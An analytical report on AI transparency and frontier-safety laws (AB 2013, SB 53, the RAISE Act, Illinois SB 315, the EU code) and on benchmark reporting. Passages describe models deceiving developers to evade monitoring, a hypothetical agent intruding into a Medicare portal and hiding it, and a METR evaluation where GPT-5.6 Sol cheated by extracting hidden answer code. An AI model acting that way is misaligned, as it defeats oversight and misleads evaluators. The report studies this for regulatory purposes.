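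The researchers concluded that none of the three filings was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. The Mondaq alert comparing OpenAI's filing with Anthropic's likewise found that neither company named any datasets. Anthropic said it collects public web content with a general-purpose crawler, while OpenAI did not describe its method. Anthropic also wrote that personal information appears in its web data "incidentally" and described techniques for keeping it out of the model's answers.

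xAI has posted a summary even though it is suing to stop the law. Popular AI reports that this summary, like OpenAI's, names broad groups of sources. OpenAI also says it began collecting data around 2018, so a copyright holder has to consider a period of many years.

This comparison covers four large companies, but the law also applies to many small developers, whose filings may be better or worse. Still, the four have the most to spend on legal advice, and smaller firms are likely to copy them. The alert on Mondaq reports that many developers seemed to be waiting for such examples before deciding how much to publish. If so, the early filings could establish what "high-level" means in practice before any court rules on it.

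### The lawsuit over AB 2013

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. It claims violations of the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* sets out. Its main arguments concern trade secrets, free speech and vagueness.

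The trade-secret argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. AI companies invest heavily in finding, selecting and cleaning data, and these choices can help one model outperform another. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. The harm would be permanent, because a trade secret loses its value once competitors know it.

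California replies that xAI has not identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that District Judge Jesus Bernal also found xAI's claim too abstract. To succeed, xAI had to show that the information the law requires qualifies as a trade secret. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of its reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. Courts can accept evidence under seal, so a company can describe a secret to the judge without making it public.

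The free-speech argument is that California is forcing xAI to speak about how it builds Grok. Its outcome depends largely on which test the courts apply:

- *Strict scrutiny*, which xAI wants, would require California to prove a compelling interest and a rule closely tailored to it. Few laws survive this test.
- *Intermediate scrutiny*, which Judge Bernal applied, demands a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the rule. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech.
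- *The Zauderer test*, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case on lawyers' advertising, is more lenient. It generally lets a state require factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service if the burden is not excessive.

xAI wants the courts to confine the *Zauderer* test to advertising that could deceive consumers, or to speech that proposes a transaction. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, warns that this would call into question other AI disclosure laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It could also affect ordinary disclosure rules in finance and other industries. The case could therefore matter far more for other laws than for the rather general statements that companies have published under AB 2013.

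xAI also argues that the law is too vague for a company to know what it must reveal. This argument has some force, since the level of detail is undefined and the twelve categories are open-ended. But the same vagueness makes it harder for xAI to show that it would have to disclose anything valuable.

California's lawyers defend training-data summaries as useful to people who want to compare AI systems or understand their biases. They also argue that the summaries are too general to expose trade secrets. Both claims can be true, but summaries that general may not help customers much.

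On 4 March 2026, Judge Bernal refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law for xAI while the case continues. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but the company had to show that it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not rule that the law is constitutional.

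xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which summarises the free-speech institute's own brief, supports California on the ground that the public needs to know more about how companies build these systems. A group of 28 scholars and civil society organisations also backed the state.

*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges at the 18 November hearing seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. However, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The appeals court had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force, and the district court has paused its proceedings until the appeal is over.

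### Three fallacies about disclosure

The lawsuit concerns whether a state may demand these summaries. In a January 2026 paper, Shen and colleagues ask whether such summaries achieve anything. They identify three mistaken assumptions behind data-transparency laws, each of which leaves a gap between a law's aims and its results.

Legislators need a particular kind of information about data to serve their purpose, but they may assume that any information will do. The researchers distinguish between describing a dataset and giving access to it. Access can mean answering whether a particular document is in the dataset, providing a sample, or opening the whole dataset.

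A description of the training data is enough for some purposes. A customer who wants to avoid models trained on personal information only needs an honest yes or no. But a blogger who wants to know whether the dataset contains her pages needs more than that, and someone checking whether the data represents the population fairly needs a large random sample or the full dataset.

Neither law provides that access. The European list of domains comes closer for large websites, because it confirms that the developer scraped them. It does not help a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's sites, or a person whose name appears in a scraped forum. AB 2013 leaves the larger gap, because its supporters hoped the same general statements would protect consumers, reduce bias and ease copyright problems.

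Disclosing more about training data would not always help. A developer can reduce a model's bias by giving some examples more weight during training, even if the dataset is unbalanced, so someone worried about unfair treatment may learn more from tests of the finished model than from a perfect description of its data.

A law can require a disclosure without ensuring that companies publish it or that it is true. The EU is well ahead on publication because it has a responsible authority, a standard form, a deadline and large fines. Shen and colleagues cite the maximum fine under the AI Act's rules on chatbots and AI-generated content, which is the same as the maximum for general-purpose models.

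California has not assigned enforcement of the law to a particular agency, although its Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce it. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, which is difficult for an author whose complaint is that the company used her book. They can obtain a court order or restitution, but not civil penalties. A candid summary could also help copyright holders sue the developer, so a company might prefer to risk the modest penalties for saying too little.

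Checking whether a summary is true is difficult under both laws. A model may have learned from a text without repeating it, so a failed attempt to extract a passage does not prove that the passage was absent from the data. Models can also complete some passages word for word without having trained on them. Even an inspector with access to the data can miss a paraphrase or translation when searching for exact phrases.

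The Commission can compare a public summary with the confidential documentation. A contradiction between the two gives it a reason to investigate, but agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy because the same company wrote both.

Website owners could also plant a *canary*, a piece of text that exists nowhere else, and later test a model for signs that it was trained on that text. Shen and colleagues want more research on canaries that survive a developer's attempts to remove them. A positive result could show that the summary omitted one site, but not that the rest of the summary is complete.

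Food labelling, which inspired much of the work on data disclosure, suggests that official checks are easy to neglect. In random samples from 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but it later stopped verifying labels by random sampling. Training data is also harder to check, because no test can reveal the full contents of a dataset the way a laboratory test can measure the vitamins in food.

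A complete and accurate disclosure has an effect only if somebody can act on it. Most people won't read a list of 20,000 domains, but journalists, researchers and copyright organisations might, so Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for these intermediaries. The European form suits them better than AB 2013 does, because they can search the lists and compare providers. AB 2013 has no common format, so an intermediary first has to work out whether two companies mean the same thing by "publicly available data".

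Customers also need an alternative. A customer who objects to training on copyrighted web pages can't switch models if every capable model has learned from them. The Californian filings illustrate the problem, since the companies give similar answers on copyright and personal information.

Companies may also respond by changing what they disclose instead of what they do. After the United States introduced labelling rules for sesame, an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, partly because companies had little to fear from overreporting. A developer that writes "may include material protected by copyright" is similarly safe whether its dataset contains a handful of protected works or millions. The European rule makes this answer harder to give because the developer has to name domains.

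The owner of a website named in a training-data summary can ask for payment, object to further scraping or complain that the developer ignored an opt-out. Whether developers then change their data depends on copyright law as well as disclosure. In the EU, a provider must respect valid opt-outs. In the United States, the courts are still deciding when training on copyrighted works counts as fair use. If they decide it generally does, an American author could learn that a company used her book and still have no right to stop it.

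## Laws on safety frameworks and incident reports

Laws on safety frameworks and incident reports concern the most severe harm that an AI model could cause, and what its developer does to prevent it. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first state law in the US aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois have adopted most of its wording, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a chapter on the same subject.

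### Holding developers to their own rules

All four texts rely on a *safety framework*, a developer's written account of how it identifies severe risks, tests its models for them and limits them. The three state laws then work in much the same way:

1. A large developer writes a framework and publishes it.
2. With each new frontier model, it publishes a report on how it applied the framework.
3. It tells a state authority about serious incidents.
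4. If it breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty.

For example, a developer might promise in its framework not to release any model that could help someone make a biological weapon until an outside team has tried to defeat the safeguards. None of the state laws requires that test, but once the developer has made the promise, it breaks the law if it releases such a model without the test.

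California chose this design after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom also convened the working group that produced the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, published in June 2025. Legislative staff at the California State Assembly described SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" meant to carry out the report's recommendations. They noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The working group also recommended independent testing, but under SB 53 a large developer only has to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, and it may say that they were not involved.

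Developers should have some say over what goes in their frameworks, because tests for dangerous capabilities change with every generation of models and a law that named them would soon be out of date. However, the attorney general can enforce a promise to run a specific test but can enforce little in a promise of "appropriate evaluation", so the more careful developer takes on more legal risk.

### Which developers the laws cover

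AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an annotated copy of the statute, defines a *frontier model* as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and a *frontier developer* as anyone who trains one. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same figures. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

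Outsiders can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A *parameter* is one of the model's weights, and a *token* is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and training needs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only the active ones.

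Training a model with one trillion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25, operations. This is well above the European threshold but 10% below the American one, so the model's developer has duties in the EU but none yet under the three state laws.

Developers usually train a model further after this first run, for example by *fine-tuning* it on selected examples or by *reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task and the training procedure rewards the good ones. SB 53 explicitly adds the compute for both to the total. If the developer spends another 2 × 10^25 operations on such training, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model in all three states. A developer that planned the extra training from the beginning is already a frontier developer at that point,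 because SB 53 also counts compute that a developer "intends to use".

The formula is approximate, and a small error matters this close to the threshold. It also works less well for reinforcement learning, where producing the model's attempts can take more compute than learning from them. The statute counts "computing for" reinforcement learning without separating these two uses. Only the developer has the records to calculate the actual total.

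SB 53 is less clear when two companies share the training. One company might train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and release it openly, and another might train it further with 2 × 10^25. The law's definition of a frontier model counts the original run towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, so the finished model qualifies. But its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used". Neither company used 10^26 operations itself, so the second could plausibly argue that it is not covered. In the EU, Commission guidelines from July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Here a third would be 3 × 10^25, so the second company would fall below that threshold.

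The revenue threshold determines how much a developer has to do. A start-up with revenues of $300 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report on the model and notify the state of serious incidents, but it does not need a framework. All three state laws also limit their main civil penalties to *large* frontier developers, so the start-up does not face those penalties if it fails to report an incident.

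Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, but it is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is, since better methods can produce the same abilities with less compute. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

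### What California requires

SB 53 deals only with *catastrophic risk*, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The law also does not cover information that people can readily find in similar form elsewhere.

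A large developer's framework has to address ten topics, which fall into four groups:

- *Thresholds and safeguards*: the capability levels at which a model could become catastrophic, the safeguards for them, and how the developer reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself.
- *Outside input*: the developer's use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and the standards and industry practices it follows.
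- *Security*: how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, and how it responds to serious incidents.
- *Internal control*: who makes sure that staff follow the framework, when the developer updates it, and how it manages the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

Voluntary standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 may have a legal role when a developer commits to one in its safety framework, because the state can penalise the developer for then ignoring it.

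The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The law does not forbid weakening a framework, so a developer can remove a promise it finds inconvenient as long as it gives a reason. The main consequence is public criticism. Because of the 30-day period, outsiders may learn of the change only after the developer has released a model under the weaker rules.

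*Transparency reports* on individual models are due no later than the model's release. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses, its languages, and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took under the framework. It can include all this in a system card, which many companies already publish with a new model.

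Under SB 53, a developer may redact parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law gives no state authority a routine right to read that text, so nobody outside the company normally checks whether a redaction was justified.

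Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they do so in good faith and the statement is reasonable at the time. Large developers likewise may not misstate how well they follow their frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to qualify as a large developer. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

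California has few ways to detect a breach from outside, so the law protects employees who report one. The protection covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. They can report to the attorney general or a federal authority. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on its investigation. Employees without those responsibilities have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

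### What New York, Illinois and the EU change

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The European counterpart is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The table shows where each differs from California's law.

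| | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (Safety and Security chapter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework from 1 January 2028 | In use since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| Developers covered | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Signatories with systemic-risk models; no revenue threshold |
| Framework | Must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic | No major difference | Must define risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk |
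| Readers of the framework | The public | The public | The AI Office, without redactions; the public gets a summary where this helps to assess or reduce risk |
| Report on each model | No major difference | Risk summaries must be machine-readable | Goes to the AI Office |
| Internal-use summaries | State office must agree to any schedule other than quarterly | State agency must agree to any other schedule | No quarterly summary; risk assessment covers the model's whole life |
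| Ordinary incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, to two authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Registration | Every two years, with a share of the state's costs | Every year, with a share of the state's costs | Notice to the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk criteria |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Fines under the AI Act |

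Illinois also requires an annual independent audit. The frameworks required in New York and California cover the same ten topics, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. However, a Californian framework must describe how the developer "approaches" the topics, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. An attorney general could use the New York wording against a company whose framework consists of general principles.

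Registration in New York and Illinois fills a gap in California's SB 53. Outsiders can look up a listed company's revenues but cannot know how much compute it used, so they cannot reliably tell which companies the Californian law covers. New York and Illinois will publish the names of the large developers that register. A large developer that runs a frontier model in either state without registering risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

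The new office within New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules, and it may consider requiring further reports or publications. For example, it could ask for more information after an incident. In California, the legislature would have to amend the law to add such requirements.

The European chapter goes further than the state laws on how a developer must reason about risk. A signatory must define in advance which risks it would accept, describe the safeguards it would need at each risk tier, and decide before release whether the model meets its criteria. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and assess the model again. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, with the assumptions behind it.

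At least once a year after release, the signatory also assesses its own compliance and must record each departure from the framework and the reason for it. These details are useful to the AI Office, which receives each confirmed framework within five business days, but the public sees much less of them. In California, the public can read the whole published framework but has no assurance that an official has read the unredacted version.

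### What counts as an incident

The three states define a *critical safety incident* in the same words. It is one of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
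- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count. The deception category is the only one that does not require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have no duty under these definitions to report the theft.

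Most harm that people have so far traced to AI would also fall outside these definitions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists recent examples, including a $25.6 million financial scam, explicit deepfakes, and the accidental deletion of a company's code. The scam caused the largest financial loss of these, about 2.6% of the $1 billion threshold. The definitions suit a law on catastrophes and keep the authorities from receiving too many minor reports. But they leave the authorities without reports of smaller incidents that might have warned them of a larger one.

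The EU's definition covers much more. Under the AI Act, a *serious incident* can be a death or serious harm to even one person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. But if a model deceives its developer without causing any of these harms, the incident might be reportable in California and not in the EU.

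### How quickly developers must report

In California, a frontier developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York allows 72 hours, starting either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois starts the clock only at reasonable belief. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

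The European code sets its deadlines by the type of harm:

- *2 days* for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- *5 days* for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of a model's weights
- *10 days* for a death
- *15 days* for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties

The signatory then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

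Suppose engineers discover at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, that a model has been falsifying the records they use to monitor it, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer has to notify New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and California by 16 March. If the engineers also find that the model is about to shut down a hospital's equipment, the developer has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to warn an authority that can act. The European deadlines would apply only once one of the listed harms occurred.

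A short deadline lets an authority warn others while the danger continues, but the developer may not yet know what happened. The states therefore initially require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a short description. Developers can amend the report later but do not have to. European signatories have to provide the chain of events, the model's role, the harm, the corrective measures, and a root cause analysis. If an incident has caused a death and others are in imminent danger, Californian officials may therefore receive a notice sooner than European officials but still know less about the causes two months later.

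Developers may also hesitate to report because a report could become evidence against them. Under the code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with the EU's rules on data breaches, where a notice does not automatically lead to a penalty. The law firm doubts, however, that the principle will always hold in practice. The code also has signatories track relevant information before an incident, because records of a model's behaviour are easily overwritten before they are needed.

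The public learns very little from these reports. All three states exempt them from their freedom-of-information laws and publish only an anonymised, aggregated summary once a year. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that. Since only a few companies train frontier models, officials may have to leave out most of the details so that readers can't guess which company was involved.

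### An intrusion into a Medicare portal

A hypothetical intrusion into a government website shows how narrow the state definitions are. Suppose an AI *agent*, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, enters a portal of Medicare, the US health-insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It does so without permission and copies patients' records.

The agent's developer first has to determine whether the agent runs on a frontier model. If the model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, none of the three state laws requires a report, no matter how serious the intrusion is.

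If the agent runs on a frontier model, the developer checks the incident against the four categories. The category on model weights does not apply because the agent copied only patient records. The developer may well have lost control of the agent, but that counts only if someone died or suffered bodily injury, and exposing a diagnosis is neither. The answer would change if the agent had altered a patient's records and a doctor had then prescribed the wrong drug.

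The intrusion could also be a cyberattack without human oversight, which can count as a catastrophic risk, but only if the harm reaches the threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion. If each exposed record cost $200 in notices, monitoring and repairs, the agent would have to copy more than five million records to exceed $1 billion. Even then, lawyers could dispute whether such costs are "damage to, or loss of, property".

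Deception is the remaining ground for a duty to report, and the most likely one. If the agent hid the intrusion from its developer's monitoring, the developer itself would have to judge whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. It would have to do so even though the intrusion happened during a test of hacking skills, because the exception covers only tests designed to provoke deception.

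If the intrusion qualified, the developer would have to report it to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. Otherwise, it would not have to tell any of them. The portal's operator would have separate duties under health-privacy law, but those are meant to inform patients about their data, not AI regulators about a model. A similar intrusion at a European health insurer would be much more likely to count as a serious incident, because patients have a right to data protection. The deadline would be 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for a breach of fundamental-rights duties only.

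### A disputed release under SB 53

In February 2026, a watchdog group called The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards for a model at that level, to prevent it from acting deceptively or undermining human control, and that the company had released the model without them.

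OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. In its view, the framework required these safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously over long periods, and it believed the model lacked that second ability. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

An allegation by a private group does not establish a violation, and only California's attorney general can take such a case to court. Still, the dispute shows that enforcement would depend on how a court interprets the developer's own framework, which is written in technical language and has no lawmaker's intentions behind it to consult. If the court accepted any reasonable reading by the developer, developers would be safest with ambiguous frameworks. It could instead apply a principle from contract law and read unclear wording against the drafter, which would give developers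 a reason to write precisely.

### Disclosure before release

SB 53 resembles a proposal that Anthropic published in July 2025, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. Anthropic wanted a law requiring the largest developers to publish a framework and a system card and prohibiting false statements about compliance. It suggested thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research and equipment, so the law would have covered some companies below SB 53's revenue limit. Anthropic already published both kinds of document and would have had to change little, which is a reason to read its support with some caution, though the same was true of several competitors. The California legislature observed in SB 53 that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that their reporting was inconsistent.

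Anthropic's proposal and the public parts of SB 53 mostly concern models that customers can use. Developers often use a new model themselves for weeks or months before releasing it, to write code or conduct research, for example. An undetected fault could then affect the company's own security or the next model it trains. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the research organisation Apollo Research argued that developers should extend their frameworks to such *internal deployment* and share information about it with selected outsiders, including governments.

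SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers can choose another reasonable schedule without the office's consent, which New York and Illinois do not allow. The summaries are confidential in all three states.

Confidentiality is defensible here, because a description of an unreleased model's abilities would interest competitors and spies. But the developer designs the assessment and chooses what to include in the summary, and it does not have to tell the state that a new model is in internal use. The developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes the model available to a third party whose main purpose is something other than developing or evaluating it. A company could therefore use its most capable model internally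 for a year without publishing anything specifically about that model.

Requiring developers to publish a notice when they begin extensive internal use of a model would close this gap. The notice could state only that the model exists, which tests the developer has completed, and whether outsiders took part. Developers would object, correctly, that competitors could infer their release plans. A confidential notice to a state office would avoid that problem and still give the authorities more information than they get now.

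### State laws and federal pre-emption

The governors of California and Illinois present their laws as a substitute for federal action. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states. When JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, the Springfield Business Journal reports. People in other states can already read the frameworks that companies publish because of California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in those states as well as in the rest of the country.

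Other lawyers, including Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see the beginnings of a patchwork of state laws. This objection is stronger against state AI laws as a whole than against these three. Because the definitions match, a developer can write one framework detailed enough for New York and use it in all three states. It can also report every incident within 72 hours, which satisfies California's law too. It has to file registrations and internal-use summaries with several offices, but this is a modest expense for companies with revenues above $500 million. The laws could still diverge when New York's office writes its rules or California changes its definitions.

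A better argument for a federal law is that the federal government has more expertise. Assessing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may require classified information, which a state emergency office is unlikely to have. A single federal office could also compare incidents from all developers and warn other developers about them. It would need the authority to demand documents, which the states have largely done without.

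*Pre-emption* means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation, a few days before New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act, as the National Law Review notes. Among other measures, the order told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would pre-empt conflicting state laws.

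A presidential order cannot repeal a state law, and a federal agency can override one only if Congress has given it power over the subject. The FCC's power over communications probably does not extend to how companies test AI models. If the courts decided that it does, the effect would depend on what the federal standard required. A rule that copied SB 53 would change little, but one that required only a short product description could end the duty to publish and follow a framework.

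In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a much stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and give the department information on request. A developer that released a system without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The programme would give officials direct evidence about a model, whereas SB 53 relies on the developer's summary, but companies could release models only as fast as the department could test them.

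The state laws already allow for federal rules to replace their own. California and New York can accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least roughly as strict as theirs, though New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept federal rules in place of its entire law, but only if they also required independent audits. California's SB 53 gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it. To avoid a patchwork of local rules, SB 53 itself pre-empts city and county rules on the same subject that date from 2025 or later.

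### The case for a lighter approach

Some opponents of these laws want no such duties at either the state or federal level. They argue that nobody yet knows which safety practices work, that companies will put their effort into documents instead of safety, and that rules for today's largest developers tend to spread to smaller ones. SB 53 partly addresses these objections by letting developers choose their methods and by exempting most companies. The concern about paperwork is harder to dismiss, because the law makes it easier to penalise a company for a missing document than for a poor test.

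The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would encourage disclosure by limiting developers' liability rather than penalizing nondisclosure. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for "critical harms" caused by its model unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. It could also qualify for this protection by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

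This would give companies a strong reason to publish and exempt them from separate state rules if they already followed the European ones. But if a developer published a protocol and then carelessly left a known weakness in its safeguards, a victim who could prove negligence but not recklessness would get no compensation from the developer. SB 53, by contrast, does not change existing rights to compensation, so a developer that publishes its framework remains liable under ordinary law for the harm it causes.

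## Reporting test results so that others can judge them

The state laws on safety frameworks let a developer summarise its risk assessments, so a published test score may come without a description of the test conditions. Two evaluations from 2026 show how much a reader can get wrong by relying on a single score.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method. Its tasks are small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on whether a player finishes a game and how many actions it needs.

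To play, a model needs a *harness*, the software that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember between them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, both published on the day OpenAI launched the model:

- *The Standard harness* is the same for every company's models. Between moves, Astra kept only the notes it had selected. It scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,098.
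- *The Provider Adapter harness* uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra scored 99.9%, at a cost of $18,817.

The two runs also used different levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts. The lower score came from the "max" setting and the higher one from "high". At "max", Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in the other, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. Even at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's preferred setup.

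Astra scored 99.9% on the benchmark when the software preserved its reasoning, and 62.7% when it had to rely on its own notes. A reader who saw only the higher score would conclude that Astra had mastered the benchmark under any conditions, while one who saw only the lower score would conclude that more than a third of it was still too hard. The higher score is more useful to a company that plans to use OpenAI's features in a product, but the lower one is the right figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models.

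OpenAI opened its launch announcement by giving Astra's score as 99.9% and describing the benchmark as saturated. News outlets then compared this score with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the technology news site had made the same comparison. Astra scored about 8 times as much as Sol when both used the Standard harness, but comparing scores across harnesses raises the ratio to almost 13.

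Five weeks before Astra's launch, OpenAI reasonably argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the Standard harness had understated what Sol could do. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result on its leaderboard and labels each one.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, had a different problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It wanted to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model can complete half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, so a horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean that the model worked for 11 hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

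METR gave Sol a set of software tasks, and Sol often cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. The estimate depended on how it counted these attempts:

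| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

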